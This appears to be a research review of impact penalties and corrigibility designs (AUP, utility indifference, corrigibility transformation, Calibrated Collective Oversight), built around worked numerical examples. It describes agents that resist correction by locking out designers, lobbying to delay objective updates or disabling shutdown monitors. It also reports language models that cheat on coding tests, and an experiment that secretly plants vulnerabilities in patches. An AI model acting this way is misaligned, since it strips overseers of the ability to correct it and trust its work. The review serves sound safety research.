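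While the robot uses the detour, its average reward is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72 per step. If the designers then ask for boxes, it earns 0.8 on that step and can use the shortcut from then on, for a total of 9.8. If they ask for parts, it earns nothing on that step and 9 afterwards. These totals average 9.72. On the shortcut, the robot's average reward is 0.9 per step. Its total after the correction is 10 for boxes and 0 for parts, an average of 9.

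| | Detour, machine intact | Shortcut, machine wrecked |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step, R̄ | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Average best total once corrected, V̄ | 9.72 | 9.00 |
| POWER | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| R̄ + 0.11 × V̄ (p = 0.1) | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| R̄ + 1 × V̄ (p = 0.5) | 10.44 | 9.90 |

The robot takes the shortcut at p = 0.1, when it expects to wait ten steps for a correction, and the detour at p = 0.5, when it expects to wait two. Each step on the detour lowers average reward by 0.18, but keeping the machine intact raises the robot's expected reward after the correction by 0.72. The detour is better when the weight on that later gain is above 0.18/0.72, or 0.25, which means p above 0.2 and an average wait of less than five steps.

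The effective discount falls from 0.9 to 0.81 at p = 0.1 and to 0.45 at p = 0.5. By the usual rule of thumb, the robot looks ahead about five steps in the first case and two in the second, instead of ten. It still accounts for the more distant future, because V̄ includes everything after the correction at the full discount of 0.9.

Here the lower discount doesn't affect the choice, since each option's score stays constant from step to step. It matters when an option's losses come before its gains. Suppose the wrecked machine blocks the way, and the robot must spend two steps clearing debris before it can deliver anything. With all values recalculated at p = 0.1, the discounted scores total 8.57 for the detour and 8.10 for the shortcut, so the robot should now take the detour. If it kept the old discount of 0.9, the totals would be 16.3 and 17.0, and it would wrongly take the shortcut.

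### How the derived penalty differs from AUP

Proposition 3.12 puts the same objective in the form of an impact penalty:

R̄(sᵢ) − p/(1 − p) × [V̄(baseline state at step i) − V̄(sᵢ)]

The formula uses the inaction baseline and has much the same structure as AUP. The specified task reward corresponds to R̄, the designers' average guess at the true objective, and λ corresponds to p/(1 − p). This gives λ a more concrete meaning than in the original AUP paper.

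The weight p/(1 − p) approaches 0 as p does and grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the robot becomes less careful when it expects a longer wait. This agrees with Turner's own remark that an agent facing an extremely late correction should just maximise average reward. The thesis mistakenly says that λ grows without limit as p approaches 0, and that AUP therefore becomes more conservative when the agent expects a later correction.

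AUP penalises gains in ability, whereas the derived penalty becomes a bonus when V̄ rises above the baseline. The robot would therefore receive extra reward for repairing a broken machine, but also for gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which AUP was designed to discourage.

The derived formula and AUP also differ in whether the baseline affects decisions. In the derived formula, the baseline depends on the step number but not on the agent's actions, so subtracting it lowers every policy's score by the same amount and changes no decision. In AUP, the baseline does affect decisions because the formula takes an absolute value after the subtraction.

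A baseline that doesn't affect the agent's decisions cannot prevent interference. Turner notes that Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward is approximately a special case of Theorem 3.9, with a prior that gives equal weight to reaching each state. As the sushi example showed, preventing interference with that reward requires a reference agent, which does more than subtract a baseline value.

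Krakovna and colleagues also calculate how strong the incentive to interfere is in a world with two states. By default, the world moves from the first state to the second and can never return, but the agent can keep it in the first. An agent with only the future-task reward does so whenever the probability that the next task requires the first state is more than 1 − γ times the probability that it requires the second. With γ = 0.9, the agent allows the change only if the next task is at least ten times as likely to require the second state as the first.

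In the delayed specification game, holding on to the sushi makes sense if, under the agent's prior, future tasks probably involve the dish. The error is in the prior, which gives almost no weight to the person's wish to eat. A better prior would remove the incentive to keep the sushi, but designers would have to know more about what people want.

λ also needs a different value in AUP than in the derived objective, because AUP with a stepwise baseline penalises the robot once for wrecking the machine, while the derived objective subtracts the loss again on every step until the correction. With γ = 0.9, the repeated subtractions for a lasting loss add up to a single penalty with a weight of 0.58 at p = 0.1, or 1.82 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, a designer who set λ to 0.11 in AUP instead of 0.58 would protect the machine much less than the derived objective does.

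Turner leaves it to future research to find conditions under which AUP solves the game. He describes choosing a baseline, and deciding whether to penalise gains, as "more of an art than a science".

### Testing AUP under objectives it has not seen

Turner tested whether AUP agents do well in this game anyway. He used two of the earlier gridworlds. In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, and in Damage, it can bump into a pacing person. Each episode lasted 20 steps. A plain agent followed the best policy for the task reward, which was 1 on the goal square and 0 elsewhere. The AUP agent used the same task reward with a penalty based on random auxiliary functions.

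The experiment scored each agent as if a human had corrected it at step 10. The score adds the true reward from the first ten steps to the best discounted total the agent could still earn from its position at step 10. Neither agent saw the true objectives, which came in three forms:

- 1,000 random functions that gave each state a reward between 0 and 1
- a function that gave 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect
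- the exact opposite of that function, which made the side effect desirable and the goal undesirable

The table gives the AUP agent's score minus the plain agent's.

| True objective | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random: share of functions on which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Random: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
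| The opposite objective | −2 | −20 |

The differences in the fourth row are large partly because AUP's default discount factor is 0.996, so losing 2 on every future step adds up to 500. Turner calls these results unsurprising, because AUP was designed to pass such tests.

The last row shows the case where the designers wanted the crate in the corner. The plain agent puts it there early by accident. The AUP agent misses that reward for the first ten steps, but it can still push the crate in after the correction, so it loses only 2 points. In Options, an agent that keeps the crate free loses few points if the designers turn out to want it in the corner, and gains many if they don't.

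The results for random objectives are weaker. In Damage, the AUP agent did better on only 493 of the 1,000 functions, about what chance would give, and Turner was unsure why this world differed from Options. The test also favoured AUP, because its auxiliary functions came from the same random distribution as the objectives used for scoring.

The Damage results suggest that preserving options in general can be quite different from avoiding the harm people care about. Avoiding the person was worth 495 points when the objective mentioned them and almost nothing on average when the objective was random. The experiment compares AUP only with an agent that takes no precautions, so it doesn't show how close AUP comes to the best policy for the game.

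### What the game assumes about the human

The agent's caution depends on the quality of its prior. In the box example, the robot protects the machine at p = 0.5 because it gives parts a 10% probability. If it gave them 2%, it would take the shortcut at every value of p. A prior that leaves parts out has the same effect, so the original problem of designers failing to list something important returns. Turner acknowledges that the prior is hard to specify, and he sees existing side-effect methods as a way to get reasonable behaviour without depending heavily on the prior.

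In the game, the human has a reward for every possible state and can communicate all of these rewards in one message, but in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, the human can mention only a few attributes at a time.

People may not know what they want yet. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a retrospective on *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), starts from the observation that people often learn their preferences while they act. In the 2019 study, a person repeatedly chooses among actions whose rewards they have not yet learned. A robot intercepts each choice and may take a different action, and the person then sees the result. If people learn this way, an agent that avoids all change while it waits for a correction could delay that correction, because the human has nothing new to learn from.

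In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues drop the assumption of a single message. In their setting, the human sees something about the world that the assistant cannot, and the assistant has to learn from the human's actions over many rounds. They present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games of this kind, measuring performance by how far the results fall short of the best joint behaviour in hindsight.

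The proof of Theorem 3.9 assumes that the message is true and final, so the agent has no reason to keep any options open after the correction. As soon as the designers ask for boxes, the robot leaves the detour and drives through the machine. If they later realise that they also need parts, it is too late. An agent that expects a series of revisions would have to stay cautious after each one, and would need a new prior over what the next revision might contain. The proof does not cover this case.

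**The agent cannot influence the correction.** *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Such an agent may steer the learning towards a function that is easier to satisfy, or refuse to learn. The paper calls a learning process *unriggable* if the agent cannot steer it this way, and *uninfluenceable* if it works by learning facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

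Turner's game meets the stricter standard by assumption, because the true objective is fixed from the start and the human only reports it. Real feedback may not meet that standard. For example, if the designers choose between boxes and parts after watching the robot work, the robot could influence their choice by making one option look worse.

An agent that fully understood the game would want the human to correct it early. At p = 0.5, the robot on the detour can expect a total of 9.26 from the start, compared with 8.39 at p = 0.1. But the reward function in Theorem 3.9 has a fixed p built into it, so an agent trained on that function earns the bonus for high V̄ on every step, even if it has locked the door and no human can reach it any more to give it a new objective.

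Turner himself warns that an agent that maximises its own POWER in a world it shares with people may prevent them from correcting it, so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. It may also move too far away for them to reach it easily. An agent that preserves its own options may therefore still reduce the options people have.

The derived objective trades task reward against caution at the rate p/(1 − p), so a large enough task reward can always outweigh caution. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead keeps obedience and an AUP-style impact limit separate from the task reward and gives them strict priority over it.

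## Keeping the agent open to revision

The convergence proof assumes that the agent accepts every new proxy. But as Soares and colleagues argued, an agent that maximises its current objective has a reason to refuse.

Suppose the factory robot earns a reward of 1 per box, delivers one box per step and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. After two steps, the designers will load an objective that rewards machine parts instead. If the robot lets them, it delivers two boxes, worth 1.9, and then nothing that it currently values. If it spends the first step locking the control room, it loses one box but can deliver boxes forever afterwards, which is worth 9. Under the new objective, letting the designers in is worth 8.1 and locking them out is worth 0. The robot would lock the room even if a replacement were unlikely, because if the probability of replacement is q, leaving the room unlocked is worth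 10 − 8.1q, which is below 9 once q exceeds about 12%.

A perfect impact limit doesn't remove this conflict. Suppose the content recommender starts at (1, 3, 5, 8.06). Optimizing its first proxy, revenue plus well-being, brings both attributes to 5.74, for a score of 11.49. The human next wants to move resources from well-being to engagement, which would lower well-being to 4.58 and the first proxy's score to 10.33. An agent still optimizing the first proxy would score higher on it by blocking the switch to the second.

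A benign objective may not help either. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers agents that regard their goal as settled, and separates people's welfare from their power to override the agent. A goal of maximising human welfare rules out killing people, but it doesn't rule out making an override less likely, which need not hurt anyone. Even if it does hurt the people who hold the override, they may be few. If ten people out of a million hold it, a goal that adds up everyone's welfare gives their losses little weight. Clark accepts that nobody knows how common such agents are, and that agents with real uncertainty about their objective may prefer to defer.

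### Deferring out of uncertainty

The standard model of an agent deferring to humans is the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017). According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), the game shows that an agent will accept shutdown if it is trying to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. Such an agent infers from a shutdown request that its plan was probably bad.

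Suppose the robot has a plan that is worth either +10 or −10 to the human. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide. A human who never errs allows the plan only if it is worth +10.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Deferring pays if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
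| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never pays |

In this example, the robot should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability that the plan is harmful. The reason to defer weakens as the robot becomes more confident in the plan, whether or not that confidence is justified. A robot that is 95% sure the plan is harmless will overrule a human who errs 10% of the time, even if the plan actually has a 40% chance of doing harm. For this reason, Clark lists good calibration and human rationality as conditions for deference.

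*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* cites a finding that giving the human more information, or the agent less, can make waiting less attractive to the agent, because the agent's decision to wait itself gives the human information. Hudson raises the more basic problem that the agent must already be trying to maximise the human's utility. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, and the result offers no protection if the agent has a fixed proxy instead.

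### Paying the agent for its losses

Armstrong's utility indifference works even if the agent is certain of its objective. At each revision, it gives the agent exactly enough extra utility to offset what the agent would otherwise lose.

Suppose the robot's reward always comes from whichever objective is loaded, and from now on it could earn 10 under the old objective but only 5 under the new one. It then has a reason to prevent the change. If it could earn 20 under the new objective, it would have a reason to bring the change about. Adding a one-off reward when the objective changes, 10 − 5 = 5 in the first case or 10 − 20 = −10 in the second, gives the robot a total of 10 whether or not the objective changes.

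*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) builds this balancing reward into a general design that extends the one in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019). People can upload a new *payload* reward function through an input terminal. A permanent *container* function uses the current payload and adds the balancing reward whenever the payload changes. Holtman chose this over penalizing manipulation because an agent with a lot to gain would search for loopholes in the penalties.

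He tests the design in a simulated car factory. The first payload gives 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the agent's sixth action, people upload a new payload that gives −2 for each petrol car and still 1 for each electric car. In each step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby people to delay the upload by L steps.

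The agent loses 2 for each step of lobbying and gains about 10 for each step of delay, since it earns 20 instead of 10. Lobbying therefore becomes worthwhile when L is around 0.2. Without the balancing payment, the agent lobbies at any L above that value, and the upload never happens if L is 2 or more. With the payment, the agent never lobbies, whatever L is.

Holtman proves that the agent always takes the action it would take if its current payload were permanent, and that it is indifferent to who or what controls future uploads. The first property requires a working terminal. The second also requires that the signal inside the agent's processor affects the outside world only through the agent's actions.

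This indifference doesn't always prevent manipulation. In a second version of the factory, people who see it still making petrol cars after an upload think the system is broken and disable the petrol machinery by force. The agent never intends to ignore the upload, but it plans as if its payload were permanent, so it expects this attack. When L is between 0.4 and 0.8, it lobbies to delay the upload and therefore the attack. When L is 1 or more, it doesn't lobby, because it plans as if it could hold off the attack by lobbying after the upload.

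A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a similar point about *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. If people see that the terminal does nothing, they will try to fix the robot, so a robot that predicts this has a reason to avoid situations where people use the terminal. The reply was that this is the same leftover incentive and also affects agents with nothing left to learn.

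An agent that plans as if its objective were permanent also neglects how useful it will be after a revision. In one simulation, it interrupts production just before the new objective is uploaded to build extra petrol machinery that it never uses. In another, the electric machinery will break at step 10 unless the agent services it at step 3. The agent skips the service, switches to electric cars when asked, and soon can't build any cars. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and corrects the maintenance problem by adding a penalty to the payload.

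An AUP penalty would discourage the agent from dismantling the electric machinery for parts, another failure on Holtman's list, but it would not make the agent service the machinery, because doing nothing also lets it break. AUP would even count servicing as impact, just as it would count a repair. An agent that expects a correction, as in the delayed specification game, would have its own reason to service the machinery.

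### Rewarding actions as if the agent had refused

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* turns almost any objective into one that accepts updates. It has three steps:

1. The agent gets a free way to refuse updates, so every action comes in a version that refuses and a version that accepts. Paying to prevent updates in any other way is now a waste.
2. The agent estimates how well each action would serve the original objective if it refused updates. Both versions of the action earn this estimate as their reward.
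3. The accepting version earns a small bonus, δ.

The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action, and it does not consider later rewards. Long-term planning still affects the agent's choices through the estimate.

In Hudson's main example, an agent walks to a target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A detour leads past a button that disables the requests. Suppose the target is worth 1, γ is 0.9, the direct route takes five steps, the detour takes seven and a request comes half the time. With δ = 0.01, the values are:

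| Action | Original objective | Transformed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Direct, accept | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 0.53 | 0.54 |

If the original agent had no way to refuse, it would take the detour. The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown request if one comes.

Hudson proves that, until an update arrives, the transformed agent does as well on the original objective as an agent that could refuse the update. The proof assumes that the original objective places no intrinsic value on the agent keeping its goal, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. The second assumption fails if people treat a cooperative agent differently, although the difference probably favours the agent. The agent has an incentive not to disable the update channel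 only if disabling it has a downside for the agent, so designers have to make sure that it does.

In a gridworld with two shutdown channels, the agent was supposed to disable the unauthorised one and respect the authorised one. The transformed agent usually did so, but agents with standard rewards, bonuses for updates or forced acceptance almost never did. In a second gridworld, a large bonus for updates worked about as well as the transformation.

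The transformed agent takes the actions that would be best if it refused updates, so, like Holtman's agent, it presumably ignores what people may want next. Hudson notes that an agent that accepts updates can still do serious damage before an update arrives, or block shutdown by accident, and suggests adding conservative methods such as AUP.

### An impact penalty and deference in one agent

Aran Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines the two. In its basic form, the agent plays a single round. It can act at once and disable the off-switch, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to answer ON or OFF. It can also send the human a message. Five utilities score the result, in order of priority:

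| Utility | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| 2. Switch access | Minus the change in the expected probability that the off-switch works |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4. Low impact | Minus an AUP-style penalty |
| 5. Task | Between −B and B |

The agent may not see the full state of the world, so the penalty uses its *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. If b is the belief before the action, b′ the predicted belief afterwards, and u₁ to u_k are auxiliary functions with values between 0 and 1, then

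penalty = the average over i of |expected uᵢ under b − expected uᵢ under b′|

Suppose the agent expects an action to lower the probability that the off-switch works from 0.9 to 0.6, and the probability that the machine works from 1 to 0.8. If these two probabilities are the auxiliary functions, the penalty is the average drop, (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25.

Nayebi's penalty differs from Turner and colleagues' AUP in two ways. First, its auxiliary functions score the state itself, whereas AUP's score how well the agent could pursue a goal from that state. A designer could, however, choose functions for Nayebi's penalty that measure reachability. Second, Nayebi's no-op leaves the world unchanged, whereas AUP's lets events continue. So if a conveyor belt is about to carry sushi to a hungry person, Nayebi's penalty counts that change against the agent unless it stops the belt. The deference rule would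 require a human to approve stopping the belt, but the penalty still gives the agent a reason to propose it.

### How the weights enforce the priorities

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five utilities, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. Three further conditions make the gaps wide enough:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

In the proof, |c| must be the smallest penalty above 0 that the agent can incur. If B is 1 and |c| is 0.1, weights of 200, 102, 101, 100 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. The smallest penalty then subtracts 10 from the agent's score, while the task can add at most 2.

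This makes the fourth utility much stricter than an ordinary impact penalty, because no task benefit can outweigh even the smallest measured impact if an option with no impact is available.

By Theorem 1, the best policy under these conditions always waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps the penalty at 0 and otherwise does the task as well as it can. This covers four of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent. The fifth, that any agents it creates are also corrigible, needs more than one round. The proof doesn't use the second utility, because waiting never disables the switch.

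The proof assumes that the agent can always find a true message that leads to a penalty of 0. That can fail because the human's answer also changes the world. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 while the factory runs. If the human answers ON, the factory keeps running and the penalty is 0. If the human answers OFF, the factory stops and the penalty is 1, which lowers the agent's score by 100. The agent therefore scores best by choosing the true statements most likely to win approval. In this case, the impact penalty discourages the agent from accepting a correction. The second utility has a related flaw, because repairing a faulty off-switch changes the probability that the switch works, which lowers the score.

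Another theorem, for learned utilities, limits the probability of failure to C(e₁ + 4e₂), where e₁ is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one and e₂ is the largest error in the learned total. C is about 0.15 for the weights above, so keeping this limit below 1% with perfect planning requires an e₂ of at most 0.017, whereas scoring one false statement as true is an error of 202. The theorem requires this accuracy in every possible case, although the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error.

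### What the guarantee covers over many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the result to a discounted series of rounds in which the agent can create other agents, which inherit its five utilities. If the agent's utilities and planning are exact, it never lies, acts without approval or takes a high-impact step.

The theorem requires the advantage from behaving well in one round to exceed anything the agent could gain in all later rounds combined. Nayebi calculates that suitable weights exist only if γ is below 1/3 at best, and suggests capping rewards if γ is higher. The limit is tighter than that, because raising α₄ forces the three weights above it up as well. Meeting all the conditions together requires γ below 1/11. The agent then looks barely one step ahead, compared with about 250 steps for Turner and colleagues' agents.

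The guarantee also weakens quickly over successive rounds when the utilities contain errors. The upper bound on the probability of failure is a sum with one term per round, and each term is 1/γ times the previous one. With γ near 1/11, the bound for ten rounds is about 2.6 billion times the bound for one.

A second part of the theorem covers gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. This part is very weak, because even if the agent never fails, it guarantees only that the probability of the loss exceeding 0.5 within ten rounds is at most 98.8%.

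### Why corrigibility does not imply benefit

Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. Suppose an action is worth −2 to the human and shutdown is worth −1. If the human approves everything, a fully corrigible agent waits for approval, gets it and takes the action, so the human ends up with −2 instead of −1. An agent that disables its off-switch and takes an action worth slightly more than 0 is beneficial but not corrigible.

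In Hudson's experiment, language models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor that would shut them down if it detected the cheating. When the prompt gave them the transformed objective, they disabled the monitor in 1% of cases instead of 73%, but they still cheated in 92%.

To show that corrigibility is beneficial, Nayebi adds two assumptions. The human must answer OFF whenever the proposed action looks worse than shutdown, given what they know, and shutdown must not be harmful on average. Under these assumptions, the expected task utility in one round is at least 0.

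Over many rounds, the paper's formula guarantees a benefit only if expected task utility is at least B in every round. Since B is also the highest possible utility, every round would have to be perfect, and the formula would then allow no error. The many-round theorem is therefore informative about obedience but provides almost no information about benefit.

### Non-obstruction

Turner offers a way to compare corrigibility and low impact by what they leave people able to do. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if turning it on doesn't reduce how well people could achieve any of them. For every goal P in the set,

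value people can achieve for P with the AI on ≥ value they can achieve for P with it off

Suppose the factory's AI was built to deliver boxes, and that without it people can make either 4 boxes or 4 parts a day. The numbers below show what people could achieve if they turned out to want boxes, and what they could achieve if they turned out to want parts.

| AI | If they want boxes | If they want parts | Non-obstructive? |
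|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 4 | 4 | – |
| Resists correction and wrecks the machine | 10 | 0 | No |
| Corrigible, and corrected in time | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Corrigible, but wrecks the machine first | 10 | 0 | No |
| Low impact, but not correctable | 8 | 4 | Yes |

The corrigible AI protects people's goals by letting them redirect it, while the low-impact AI protects those goals by leaving people the means to act on their own. If they want parts, though, they lose the low-impact AI's help.

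Non-obstruction is defined by outcomes, so an AI can obstruct people without intending to. Whether an AI counts as obstructive also depends on which goals are in the set. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah agreed that non-obstruction is a useful aim if the danger comes from AIs that maximise the wrong reward function. He did not much like that view of the danger, though he thought he was probably in the minority.

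### Whether an impact penalty is enough

In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the full version of AUP kept the agent from disabling its off-switch, but this also requires a penalty strong enough for the task.

Suppose operators will switch the robot off with probability q if it does nothing. Each auxiliary goal then has 1 − q times the value it would have if the robot stayed on. Disabling the switch restores the full value, so PENALTY ÷ SCALE is q/(1 − q). If the robot's remaining work is worth 10, disabling the switch also raises its expected task reward by 10q. The penalty outweighs this gain only if λ is above 10(1 − q), which is 9 for q = 0.1 and 9.9 for q = 0.01. If the work were worth 1,000, λ would have to be a hundred times as large, which could stop the robot from working at all.

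AUP does much less to protect a change of objective, which is the kind of revision the convergence result relies on. Unlike a shutdown, a new task reward doesn't change how well the agent could achieve its auxiliary goals if it pursued them. If the robot locks the control room so that nobody can load a new objective, its auxiliary values hardly change, so it incurs almost no penalty. Designers could add an auxiliary function for a working update terminal, much as Nayebi does for the off-switch, but they would have to think of it in advance.

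An AUP penalty can also discourage the agent from accepting a correction if accepting requires it to act. If operators can switch the robot off themselves, it can accept by doing nothing, which incurs no penalty. If the robot has to drive to a service bay and connect itself, each step that changes its abilities compared with standing still adds to the penalty. Designers can reduce this problem by making corrections take effect unless the agent intervenes.

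### Does the convergence result assume its own solution?

A reader of the Alignment Newsletter said that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sounded great for studying what happens "after we're able to implement corrigibility and impact measures". The proof does assume an agent that accepts every proxy and leaves every unmentioned attribute alone, but it doesn't show how to build an agent with either property.

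The best reply is that the proof shows what those two properties would achieve together, which is not obvious, since each alone can fall short of the optimum. The proof also gives designers a specific target, an agent that pursues each proxy as if it were final but still lets people replace it. Holtman proves something close to this for his agent, and Hudson does so for the transformed one. Their proofs have conditions of their own, but neither assumes that the agent is already corrigible.

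This reply works better for corrigibility than for the impact limit. None of these designs can hold every unmentioned attribute fixed.

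## Penalties and revised objectives in language-model agents

Relative reachability and AUP need reachabilities or Q-values, which nobody can compute exactly for an agent that edits software or plays through a story. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati replace them with scores from other evaluators, such as language models. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), also adjusts the penalty strength λ after every result, so designers don't have to find a good value in advance.

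### How Calibrated Collective Oversight works

Each round has five steps:

1. The agent lists candidate actions and gives each one a utility U. One candidate is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or making a minimal change.
2. Several *overseers*, which can be weaker models, score every candidate.
3. The penalty Δ for a candidate is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between its score and the baseline's score.
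4. The agent takes the candidate with the highest U − λΔ. Ties go to the baseline.
5. A person or a test reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and λ changes for the next round:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss that people will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty strengthens after a loss above α and weakens after a loss below it.

The penalty has the same form as AUP's, with overseers' scores in place of Q-values. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. But because the formula uses absolute differences, a candidate they rate safer than the baseline gets the same penalty as one they rate more dangerous by the same amount.

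Suppose a coding agent offers three fixes for a bug, and two overseers rate how safe each one looks on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Fix | U | Overseers' scores | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |
| Minimal (baseline) | 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0 |

The thorough fix always contains a security flaw, which counts as a loss of 1, and the same three options come up in every round. With α = 0.1, η = 0.3 and a starting λ of 0.5, the first three updates are:

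| Round | λ | Thorough | Medium | Minimal | Choice | Loss | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Thorough | 1 | 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.30 | Medium | 0 | 0.77 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.30 | Medium | 0 | 0.74 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.71 |

λ then keeps falling by 0.03 per round. In round 8 it reaches 0.59, the thorough fix scores highest again, and the agent deploys another flaw. From then on this happens every tenth round, which is exactly the 10% that α allows. Any fixed λ between 0.6 and 3 would have made the agent choose the medium fix every time. CCO doesn't settle at such a value because λ falls after every round without a loss.

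### What the guarantee covers

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T rounds is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] ÷ T

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and λ̄ is the value from which the agent always chooses the baseline. In the example λ̄ is 3, so the limit is 19.3% after 100 rounds and 10.9% after 1,000. The actual rate after 100 rounds is 11%.

In the proof, each round adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, so the rise in λ over all rounds measures how far total loss has exceeded the allowance. λ cannot rise more than one step above λ̄, because at or above λ̄ the agent chooses only the baseline, which is assumed to cause no loss. The excess is therefore bounded, and its effect on the average loss shrinks as T grows. This holds for any sequence of tasks, even one an adversary picks.

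This works even if the overseers are poor judges, as long as they give every candidate except the baseline a total penalty above 0. If they judge badly, λ rises until the agent does little except follow the baseline. The baseline therefore has to be harmless in every situation. Letting go of the wheel, for example, would not be a harmless baseline for an agent driving a car.

The guarantee limits a long-run rate, so it doesn't protect against a single irreversible loss. If a robot wrecks an irreplaceable machine in round 1, λ goes up only for round 2, too late to protect the machine. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

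It also covers only reported losses. Harm that nobody notices counts as 0 and makes the agent less cautious. If reviewers catch half of all security flaws, CCO can hold the reported rate at 10% while the true rate is 20%. Random errors that cancel out matter much less. A reporting delay of up to D rounds adds at most D/T to the limit.

After a long run without reported losses, λ can fall below 0, and the agent then earns a bonus for actions that the overseers score differently from the baseline. The coding experiment below prevents this by keeping λ at or above 0, which leaves the guarantee intact.

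### Tests on software and text games

The first test uses SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported issues from real software projects, with tests that check whether a patch resolves each issue. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches per issue with different amounts of effort, and the one with the least effort was the baseline. With 50% probability, the experimenters secretly instructed the agent to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch, which also had the highest utility. Ten overseers, all calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

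| Rule | Vulnerable patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of vulnerable patches are close to their targets, but given the theorem, we should expect this even with poor overseers. If the overseers are good, the last column should show more solved issues at the same rate of vulnerabilities. A lottery that picks the thorough patch for 17.6% of issues and the minimal patch for the rest would, on average, choose 9.7% vulnerable patches, the same as CCO, and solve 15.0% of issues. CCO solved 15.3%, which is one more issue out of 300, and its advantage at the other targets is between one and four issues. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the controller works, but weak evidence that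 the overseers could recognise the vulnerable patches.

Compared with always choosing the minimal patch, CCO at α = 0.10 solved only ten more issues but deployed 29 vulnerabilities.

Unlike the lottery, CCO doesn't require advance knowledge of how often the thorough patch is vulnerable. Overman and Bayati raised that probability from 20% to 80% partway through a run and compared CCO with a majority vote among the overseers, whose acceptance threshold also adapted. With a target of 5%, CCO let through 6.1% in the 80% phase, compared with 18.2% for the vote.

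The second test uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions, and five Haiku overseers each judged one concern, such as honesty or fairness. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. Only violations beyond that minimum counted as losses. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

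| Rule | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |
| CCO, α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| CCO, α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| CCO, α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At α = 0.15, the agent earned about as much as the unconstrained agent with roughly 40% fewer violations. Overman and Bayati suggest that the game often rewards ethical play. The setup also favored CCO, because separate Sonnet calls counted the violations of every option, and those counts could have been used to pick the safest action without any overseers.

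### Penalising harmful steps during training

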